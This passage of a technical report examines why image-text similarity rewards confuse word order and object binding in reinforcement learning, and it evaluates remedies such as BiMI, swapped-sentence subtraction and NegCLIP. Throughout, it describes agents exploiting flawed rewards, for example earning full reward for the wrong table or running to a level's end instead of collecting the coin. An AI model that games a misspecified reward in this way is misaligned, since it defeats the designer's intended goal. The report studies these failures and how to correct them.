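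Even when a swapped pair scores high, the correct pair may score slightly higher, and an agent learns from such differences. The original pair and the two swap tests supply only three of the four scores needed for the interaction contrast Δ. Huang and colleagues don't describe a test for the fourth, which pairs the swapped recordings with the swapped instructions. They also tested the order of steps, not binding, so the results don't show how these models would treat a red cube and a blue ball.

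### What the poor rewards did to learning

Huang and colleagues then trained agents with these rewards plus the games' own rare rewards. For comparison, they trained some agents with no extra reward and others with DEIR, a bonus for exploring new situations. The scores combine success rates on the separate instructions, and higher is better.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
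|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, the agents did clearly worse with a similarity reward than with no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the difference was small.

Word order can't explain much of this damage. The agents worked through the instructions one sentence at a time, and a separate counter advanced to the next sentence once the agent had collected enough reward. So the image-text model could confuse the order of steps within a sentence, but not the order of the sentences. The agents also earned rewards for obviously wrong behaviour, such as falling off cliffs in Montezuma's Revenge.

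*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar failures with a simulated robot arm, though neither involves swapped words. An agent told to close a window moved its gripper close to the window but never touched the handle. Another agent, told to open a door, moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door but left the door shut. Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between the simulator's images and those in the image-text model's training data.

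Huang and colleagues found that an agent trained with ELLM- did badly, even though 98% of the pairs that ELLM- scored above a cut-off on held-out Crafter recordings were correct matches. Recordings of expert play contain few of the odd situations that a learning agent creates, and the agent returns to any that earn a reward.

One experiment does isolate the effect of order. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the task was to leave through a particular door, Huang and colleagues replaced the image-text model with code that could read the agent's position. One version of this simulated reward was perfect, another also gave small rewards for getting near the right places, and a third recognized each step perfectly but rewarded the steps in any order. The agents also received RND, another exploration bonus.

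| Reward added to RND | Learning speed | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards near the right places | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Steps rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Learning speed here is the area under the curve of total reward during training. The agents with the order-blind reward kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door". They couldn't get through the door because they hadn't fetched the key.

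This is strong evidence that ignoring the order of steps can ruin learning, even when a reward recognizes every step. But it doesn't show an agent achieving a swapped goal, because the game enforces the order and an agent could never go through the door before fetching the key. An agent that completed all the steps would still have earned the highest total reward. The agents got stuck on an easy part of the task and visibly failed to reach the exit. With a cube and a ball, by contrast, the agent can complete the wrong table and earn the full reward.

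Huang and colleagues conclude more generally that false rewards do more harm than missing ones. In a test with simulated rewards, they either removed some percentage of the correct rewards or added small false rewards across the same percentage of the map, and the false rewards did more damage. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because 10% of a map contains many more places than 10% of its goals. Their theoretical argument shows only that false rewards loosen an upper bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy, which doesn't prove that the agent does worse.

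### A stricter reward

To reduce false rewards, Huang and colleagues propose BiMI. It pays the agent only once per instruction, and only if the similarity score reaches a threshold q. They set q so that about 90% of known correct pairs would pass. The reward is

max( 1[score ≥ q] − p, 0 ),

where 1[score ≥ q] is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The number p is the share of time steps in which the instruction's score reached the threshold under the previous version of the policy. An instruction that seems to succeed all the time therefore earns little.

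In Minigrid, BiMI raised the score from 12.4 to 37.5 with Pixl2R and from 19.4 to 33.6 with ELLM-. The gains were small in Montezuma's Revenge. Scores fell in Crafter, partly because the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking and BiMI gives smaller rewards for frequent successes. Averaged over the three games, BiMI improved scores by 67% with Pixl2R and 22% with ELLM-.

Combining BiMI with DEIR worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0.267 and 0.279, compared with 0.174 for DEIR alone. In Minigrid the combination barely beat DEIR alone, and in Crafter it still scored lower than training with no extra reward.

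BiMI can't restore lost word order. If two instructions get the same score for every recording, they reach the threshold at the same moments and have the same p, so they earn the same reward. If the scores differ slightly and the threshold happens to fall between them, BiMI turns the small difference in score into a large difference in reward, whichever table has the higher score.

### Newer rewards and models

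Reward-Zero (Zhang et al., 2026) includes a small benchmark that checks whether the score rises as a task progresses. In 24 frames from six successful recordings, the score rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one frame to the next, and it rose from the first frame to the last in all six recordings.

One of the recordings shows a red cube being stacked on a green one, but no frame in the benchmark shows a green cube on a red one, and Zhang and colleagues don't score the sentence with the colors swapped. A reward that completely ignores the order of the words in the sentence could therefore get a perfect score.

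The six successful jumps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the reward includes a penalty for looking like the first frame. Suppose the last frame has a cosine of 0.95 with the first. The penalty shrinks by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. If the reward is the change in the total score, it would pass the benchmark's threshold of 0.001 even if the similarity to the goal sentence fell by almost 0.014. A green cube on a red one could pass in the same way.

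Zhang and colleagues also report that a four-legged robot learned faster and succeeded more often when trained to walk to a target. A hand-written reward already defined this task, so the result suggests that a similarity score can help an agent learn, but not that the sentence could specify the goal by itself.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of reward model, which scores a video of a robot against a task description, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The paper tests 22 such models on 2,831 recordings and measures how far each model's scores were from the correct ones on average. The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model.

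These averages don't separate binding or relation errors from other errors. A model that gives 5 instead of 3 may have confused two objects, or it may have failed to detect that the robot never let go of the cup.

Lee and colleagues created failures for training and testing by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf or to clean the pot. These changes replace words, so a model can often detect the mismatch without using word order.

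The relabelled videos still made a large difference. A smaller version of the model had an average error of 1.45 marks when trained without relabelled or shortened videos, 1.08 with relabelled videos alone, and 0.85 with both. As with CLIP, the training examples determined which differences the model learned to detect.

Lee and colleagues then used the marks to train a real robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations. They tested each resulting policy 20 times:

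| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

More accurate scores led to better robot performance here and in a separate set of simulated tasks. But each policy was tested only 20 times, so the differences between RoboReward 8B and the human could be due to chance.

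The first task's instruction was to pick up the brown monkey and move it on top of the yellow towel. Reordering the same words gives the instruction to pick up the yellow towel and move it on top of the brown monkey. A robot arm could do either, but the reported training used only the original instruction, so the 50% success rate doesn't show whether RoboReward 8B would have rewarded the opposite arrangement.

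### The missing experiment

A direct test would train some agents on "a red cube and a blue ball" and others on "a blue cube and a red ball", then compare how each group leaves the table. A small simulated table is enough. The design and predictions below are original to this report.

The sentence pairs should include some for which the reward has no excuse:

| Pair of sentences | Purpose |
|---|---|
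| a red cube and a blue ball / a blue cube and a red ball | Tests binding |
| a red cube on a green cube / a green cube on a red cube | Tests an asymmetric relation |
| a red cube and a red ball / a blue cube and a blue ball | Uses different words, so failure suggests general noise |
| a red cube and a blue ball / a blue ball and a red cube | Describes one goal, so the order should make no difference |

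The experimenters score pictures of both tables with both sentences, using varied lighting and camera angles. The scores give them Δ and L (the general bias towards scene B), so they can write down a prediction for each pair before training.

They then train agents with three rewards: a hand-written reward that is always correct, the ordinary cosine for the agent's own sentence, and the average of the cosines for the two sentences in the pair. The averaged reward has exact text-side invariance but keeps the bias between the pictures, so scene B scores L/2 higher than scene A whichever sentence the designer chose. Any difference between the agents trained on the ordinary and averaged cosines therefore comes from the effect of word order on the scores.

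In the open set-up, each agent trains on one sentence and can reach both tables in the same number of steps. In the restricted set-up, it can reach only the correct table, and the cube is always on the left. For the blue cube and red ball, the experimenters swap the two paints. After training, all agents are placed in separating scenes, where the cube can be on either side and both colours are available everywhere.

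The main measure is

D = P(A | a) − P(A | b),

the share of test episodes that end in scene A for agents trained on sentence a, minus the same share for agents trained on sentence b. If every episode ends in scene A or scene B, the average success rate over the two goals is 1/2 + D/2. The predictions for the open set-up are as follows:

| What decides the outcome | Trained on a | Trained on b | D |
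|---|---|---|---|
| Word order (Δ > \|L\|) | Scene A | Scene B | Near 1 |
| Bias towards scene B (L > \|Δ\|) | Scene B | Scene B | Near 0 |
| A tie (Δ and L both near 0) | Varies with the seed | Varies with the seed | Near 0 |
| General noise | Often neither | Often neither | Near 0, and the pair with different words fails too |

D could also be close to −1, if the scores respond to word order in the wrong direction.

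A handful of agents wouldn't be enough to estimate D precisely. If the scenes tie and each agent settles on one table at random, the standard error of D is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of agents per sentence. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.44 with 10 agents per sentence and ±0.14 with 100. Testing the same agents for longer doesn't reduce it, because the variation is between agents.

The colour pair would require 1,200 agents, one for each combination of two sentences, three rewards, two set-ups and 100 seeds. Training them would take 800 hours on one graphics processor at the 40 minutes per agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed for their small mazes.

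The restricted set-up tests the hidden case, so the experimenters should also record the training tables and rescore the test episodes with each agent's own training reward. Some agents may learn "red on the left, blue on the right". If the choice of training tables causes this mistake, it should be about as common with the hand-written reward as with the averaged one, but rescoring should clearly reveal it only with the hand-written reward. If the mistake is clearly more common with the averaged reward, the exact sizes of the training scores must also affect which goal the agent learns.

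A second version would use agents that read their instructions and already follow both sentences 90% of the time. If the reward ignores word order and favours one table, further training should raise the reward while success on one of the sentences falls sharply. The monkey and the towel would make a good test on a real robot if the robot can carry out both instructions before training starts.

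## What additional information would settle the goal

If a goal sentence and its swapped version earn the same reward in every scene, neither new training tables nor minimax regret can separate them. A remedy can work only if something in training differs between the intended goal and the swapped one. That difference can come from the score, a more explicit statement of the goal, or someone who knows what the designer wants.

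As before, sentence a fits scene A, which has a red cube and a blue ball, and sentence b fits scene B, which has a blue cube and a red ball. Derivations and invented numbers without a cited source are original to this report.

### Subtracting the score of the swapped sentence

A designer who wants scene A also knows which sentence she doesn't mean. She can subtract its score:

R*(s, g) = R(s, g) − R(s, g′),

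where g′ is the swapped version of g. For sentence a, scene A then leads scene B by

R*(A, a) − R*(B, a) = R(A, a) − R(A, b) − R(B, a) + R(B, b) = Δ.

For sentence b, scene B leads scene A by the same amount. A bias towards one scene, such as better light on the red ball, raises that scene's score under both sentences, so it cancels out. The intended scene therefore scores higher than the swapped one for both goals whenever Δ is above zero. With the ordinary score, this holds only if Δ is also larger than the bias L.

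In the earlier invented example, Δ was 0.003 and L was 0.011:

| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Score under sentence a | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| Score under sentence b | 0.306 | 0.313 |
| Reward for a after subtraction | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Reward for b after subtraction | −0.004 | −0.001 |

The ordinary score for sentence a favours scene B. After the subtraction, scene A leads by 0.003 for sentence a, and scene B leads by 0.003 for sentence b.

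The last row also shows a weakness of the subtraction, which removes everything the two sentences have in common, including the credit for having one red and one blue object. A table with two blue objects might score 0.24 under both sentences, so its reward would be 0. That is more than −0.001, so an agent trained on sentence b would do best to leave both objects blue.

To keep that credit, the designer can add the difference to the ordinary score with a weight λ:

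R(s, g) + λ [R(s, g) − R(s, g′)].

Scene A's lead under sentence a is now ((1 + 2λ)Δ − L)/2, and scene B's lead under sentence b is ((1 + 2λ)Δ + L)/2. Both are positive if (1 + 2λ)Δ is larger than |L|, which in the example requires λ above 4/3. With λ = 2, scenes A and B score 0.318 and 0.316 for sentence a, and 0.298 and 0.311 for sentence b. The table with two blue objects still scores 0.24. A larger λ corrects a stronger bias, but it also magnifies accidental differences between the scores for the two sentences.

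None of this helps if Δ is zero. Under text-side invariance, the difference is 0 for every scene, and under scene-side invariance, it is the same for scenes A and B. If Δ is negative, the subtraction makes the reward wrong for both goals. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, CLIP's Δ was positive in 78% of the examples with swapped colours. The subtraction would make the reward right for both goals in those examples and wrong for both in the other 22%, except where Δ was zero.

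The designer also has to subtract the right sentence. "A red cube left of a blue ball" has three swapped versions. If she subtracts "a blue cube left of a red ball", the part of the score that depends on position cancels, because both sentences place the cube on the left. If the model scores binding and position separately and adds the results, subtracting the average of all three swapped versions keeps both distinctions. Three coloured objects in a row have 35 swapped versions, but the text encoder needs to process each only once. "A blue ball and a red cube" would be useless as a baseline for sentence a, because it describes the same scene.

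### A neutral sentence as the baseline

Rocamonde and colleagues proposed a related method, goal-baseline regularization. Its second sentence describes the setting without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" for "a humanoid robot kneeling", or "pole and cart" for the balancing task. Let v, w and u be the vectors of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length 1. The reward is

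1 − ½ ‖ αp + (1 − α)v − w ‖²,

where p is the point closest to v on the straight line through u and w. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the method moves the image's vector towards that line.

The reward is the ordinary cosine when α = 0 and depends only on the image's position along the line when α = 1. Multiplying out the square shows that any other setting gives a weighted average of these two rewards, with weight (1 − α)² on the cosine. At α = 0.5, for example, the cosine has a weight of one quarter.

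The position along the line depends on the image only through v · w − v · u, the goal's score minus the baseline's score. If the designer used the swapped sentence as the baseline and set α to 1, the method would rank scenes in the same order as the subtraction, as long as no image lies beyond w on the line.

A neutral baseline is less reliable for this purpose. In the invented example, scene B leads by 0.004 under sentence a and by 0.007 under sentence b. Subtracting the score for "a cube and a ball" corrects the reward for both goals only if scene B's lead under that neutral sentence is between those two values. If that lead is 0.005, scene A scores higher by 0.001 for sentence a, and scene B scores higher by 0.002 for sentence b. If it is 0.002, scene B still scores higher for both. If the text encoder gives sentences a and b the same vector, the two goals have identical rewards whatever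 neutral sentence and α are used.

Rocamonde and colleagues found that regularization brought the scores for kneeling closer to human judgements of which images showed it, especially with smaller models. For the three poses the humanoid had failed to learn reliably, a regularization strength of 0.2 made little difference, and higher strengths made the results worse. They used only neutral baselines, so these experiments don't test the swapped-sentence version.

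### Training on swapped captions

If Δ is zero or negative, the model's scores have to change. The best-known attempt to change them is NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained. Software swaps nouns and adjectives in each caption and adds the result to the training batch as a wrong answer, or hard negative, so a batch of N images has 2N captions.

This puts strong pressure on the model to learn word order, because ignoring it now adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss on every picture, compared with about 0.002 in the earlier estimate for ordinary training.

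Koishigarina and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 75%. SugarCrepe is a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible, so a model can't easily reject them for sounding odd. Their own linear map, applied to the text vectors, reached 74%.

Such gains may be specific to the benchmark. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, object that models learn the rules used to alter the captions. They also tested models on SugarCrepe++, which adds a second correct caption in different words and requires the model to score both correct captions above the wrong one. Random guessing is right half the time on SugarCrepe and a third of the time on SugarCrepe++. The last column shows how often each model correctly names the main object in a photograph.

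| Model | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (B/32) | 62.7% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| CE-CLIP | 74.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| SigLIP | 65.8% | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP, further training | 69.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
| C²LIP | 73.1% | 55.2% | 73.5% |

The objection fits CE-CLIP, another model trained on altered captions. It nearly matches NegCLIP on SugarCrepe but falls to about chance on SugarCrepe++, well below ordinary CLIP. NegCLIP does better than CLIP on both, so at least part of its gain carries over to new wording. But in the earlier tests NegCLIP stayed at 50% on left and right, relations a robot often needs.

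Pham and colleagues propose an alternative, C²LIP, which trains SigLIP to match each picture to short phrases, such as "a red couch". Software extracts these phrases from the ordinary captions, and no altered captions are used. Many pictures contain a couch and something red, so the separate words identify the right picture less reliably than a long caption would. During training, the model also uses each phrase to select the relevant parts of the image before combining them into one vector.

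C²LIP scored 4.6 percentage points higher on swapped attributes in SugarCrepe than a model trained further on the same pictures without these additions, but only 2.0 points higher on swapped objects. The difference makes sense because "a red couch" identifies which object is red but not which of two objects is on top. The method helps less with a goal like "the left bowl on the right bowl".

In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) keep the altered captions but choose more carefully which word to alter. They prefer concrete words such as "mug", because changing them clearly changes the picture. A language model rewrites the caption and an image generator edits the picture to match, so each training example has two scenes and two sentences. The method also gives more weight to these difficult examples, since easy mismatches otherwise supply at least 72% of the training signal in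 a batch of 1,024. However, the rewritten caption typically contains a new word. A bag-of-words model can already distinguish "a mug on a table" from "a bowl on a table", so such examples don't by themselves force a model to use word order.

### Comparing every word with every patch

Kang and colleagues change the comparison by keeping CLIP's internal vectors for each piece of text and each patch of the picture, then computing the cosine for each text-patch pair. The cosines form a grid with one row per piece of text and one column per patch. A small neural network computes the score from this grid.

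The grid keeps information that a single cosine can lose. Its rows follow the order of the words in the sentence, so swapping "red" and "blue" changes which colour's row is next to the cube's row. Its columns show where in the picture each word matches. Relation words such as "left of" rarely match any one patch, so the method gives them a fixed row of random numbers that the network learns to recognize.

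| Test | CLIP (B/16) | Grid method | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp (spatial relations) | 30.5% | 63.7% | 25% |
| NCD (colours) | 63.1% | 95.7% | 50% |
| CLEVR-bind (colours and shapes) | 20.2% | 39.9% | 25% |
| ARO attributes | 61.8% | 68.1% | 50% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 60.2% | 63.8% | 50% |

The results are much better on simple captions than on the longer ones in SugarCrepe, even though a language model found the relation words and simplified the captions for SugarCrepe. The network was also trained on about 20,000 examples that paired correct captions and pictures with deliberately similar wrong ones, so the grid alone doesn't explain the improvement.

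Like ARO, the other benchmarks used to test retrained models and grids compare captions for a fixed picture. A model can therefore improve on them while a bias towards one of the two tables still determines the reward. The two remedies work well together because, if retraining makes Δ positive, subtracting the swapped sentence's score can then remove that bias.

### Splitting the sentence into objects and a relation

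A designer can also replace one difficult comparison with several easier ones. Mahmoudieh and colleagues did this for spatial relations. The user supplies the names of the objects, such as "yellow block" and "red block". For each name, the method computes a heat map of the parts of the picture that make CLIP match it, and takes the brightest point as the object's position. Fixed rules then turn the positions into captions:

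| Caption | Rule | If X and Y change places |
|---|---|---|
| X on the left of Y | X is further left | The rule requires the opposite |
| X on top of Y | X is a little higher, in roughly the same column | The rule requires the opposite |
| X close to Y | X and Y are near each other | The rule stays the same |
| X inside of Y | X and Y are very near each other | The rule stays the same |

The rules for "left of" and "on top of" make clear which object goes where, because they treat X and Y differently. The rule for "close to" is symmetric, as it should be. But the rule for "inside of" is symmetric too, so it doesn't distinguish a cup in a box from a box in a cup, which matters only if both arrangements are possible.

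Mahmoudieh and colleagues used the rules to caption pictures of randomly placed objects, rather than directly as a reward, and retrained CLIP on the captioned pictures. Agents trained with the new model learned to push two pucks together, stack a yellow block on a red one, and place a yellow block to the right of a red one. They did about as well as agents whose reward came from the objects' true positions, while the plain CLIP score failed on all three tasks. Word order can't explain every failure of the plain score, since pushing two pucks together is a symmetric goal.

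A larger experiment included stacks in both orders, such as red on yellow and yellow on red. One policy was trained to imitate the agents for 18 separate tasks. On those tasks, it averaged 29.9 points per episode when it received the goal sentence and 17.9 without any task label. These averages combine all the tasks, so they don't show how often the robot built the opposite stack.

The final reward was 1 if the goal sentence scored higher than every other goal on a list, and 0 otherwise. Even with the swapped goal on the list, this is a stricter test of the model than subtracting the scores. In the invented example, both scenes score higher under sentence a than under sentence b, so an agent trained on sentence a would get 1 for either scene and an agent trained on sentence b would get 0, even though Δ is positive.

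Splitting the sentence works only if the object names are known, the relation is on the list of rules, and the cameras show the objects clearly. Some relations need a particular viewpoint, such as a side camera for "in front of". The step that assigns objects to X and Y also has to use grammar. If an encoder that ignores word order assigned them, the rules would receive the objects in an arbitrary order.

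The rules alone also don't solve the binding problem. If a designer uses CLIP to locate a "red cube" in a picture of a blue cube and a red ball, the heat map could be brightest on either object. The blocks in these experiments had the same shape, so colour was enough to identify them. With a cube and a ball, the designer could find the cube by its shape, crop the picture around it, and compare "a red cube" with "a blue cube". The two phrases use different words and the cropped picture contains only one object, so neither text-side nor scene-side invariance would matter.

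### Keeping several possible rewards

An agent could consider several possible goals and look for evidence about which one is right, instead of trying to improve the score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on *CoinRun*, the game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin.

After the usual training with the coin at the right-hand end, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. An algorithm used unlabelled pictures from these levels to find two reward functions that fitted the original training data but disagreed in the new levels. One rewarded reaching the end and the other getting the coin. The researchers showed a person a typical high-scoring picture for each and asked which was right. The agent then trained further with the chosen reward.

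| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Uses the reward the person chose | 71.70% |

One answer made a clear difference, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

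An agent that uses both rewards can sometimes avoid choosing, because it can collect the coin and then run to the end. Scenes A and B exclude each other, so the average of their two rewards is a tie. The agent has to find out which one the designer wants, and an order-blind reward can't tell it. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of a against b = old odds × P(rewards | a) / P(rewards | b).

Both goals predict the same rewards, so the fraction is 1 and the odds never change, however many tables the agent tries. A person's answer to a question about the goal can change the odds. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to choose among the four goals that share the words of "a red cube left of a blue ball", and six are enough for the 36 goals with three coloured objects in a row.

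A language model can sometimes answer instead of the person. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the upper right corner. After two-thirds of the training, they gave recordings of the agent to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of the queries, the response mentioned that the cheese was always in the same area.

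The researchers then recorded the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and GPT-4 judged which recording was better in each of about 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for the rest of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes. The agent generalized better for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, but not when the cheese was always in the same place. This is probably because a better reward can't correct the agent if the two goals lead to the same place in every training maze.

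For the cube and the ball, the hidden case requires changing both the reward, so that it distinguishes the two tables, and the training scenes, so that the agent can produce either one. A language model could supply that reward if it interprets the goal sentence correctly and has input showing which object is red. If it receives only the similarity scores, it has no more information about the designer's goal than the agent does.

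### Four scores before training

A designer can check whether she needs any of these remedies before she trains an agent. She makes pictures of both scenes, scores each picture under both sentences, and checks whether scene A scores higher than scene B under sentence a, and whether scene B scores higher than scene A under sentence b. She can also calculate Δ from these four scores.

| Correct comparisons | Δ | What the scores imply |
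|---|---|---|
| Both | Positive | The ordinary score is right for both goals |
| One | Positive | A bias outweighs word order, and subtracting the swapped sentence's score can correct it |
| One | Zero or negative | A bias happens to favour one goal, and the other needs new information |
| Neither | Zero or negative | The scenes tie, or the model gets the goals the wrong way round |

The invented example is in the second row.

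With 50 pictures of each scene, the check takes 100 image encodings and two sentence encodings. By comparison, Rocamonde and colleagues trained each humanoid for 10 million steps. The pictures should vary in lighting, camera angle and object position. They should also include unfinished tables, such as one with two blue objects, because a correction that ranks scene A above scene B may rank an unfinished table above both.

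The designer should compare the highest-scoring pictures of the two scenes as well as the average scores, because an agent looks for the pictures that score highest. Suppose that under sentence a, scene A averages 0.310 and never exceeds 0.318, while scene B averages 0.305 but reaches 0.325 when the ball is close to the camera. An agent that can move the ball will earn more by making scene B, which is the wrong table.
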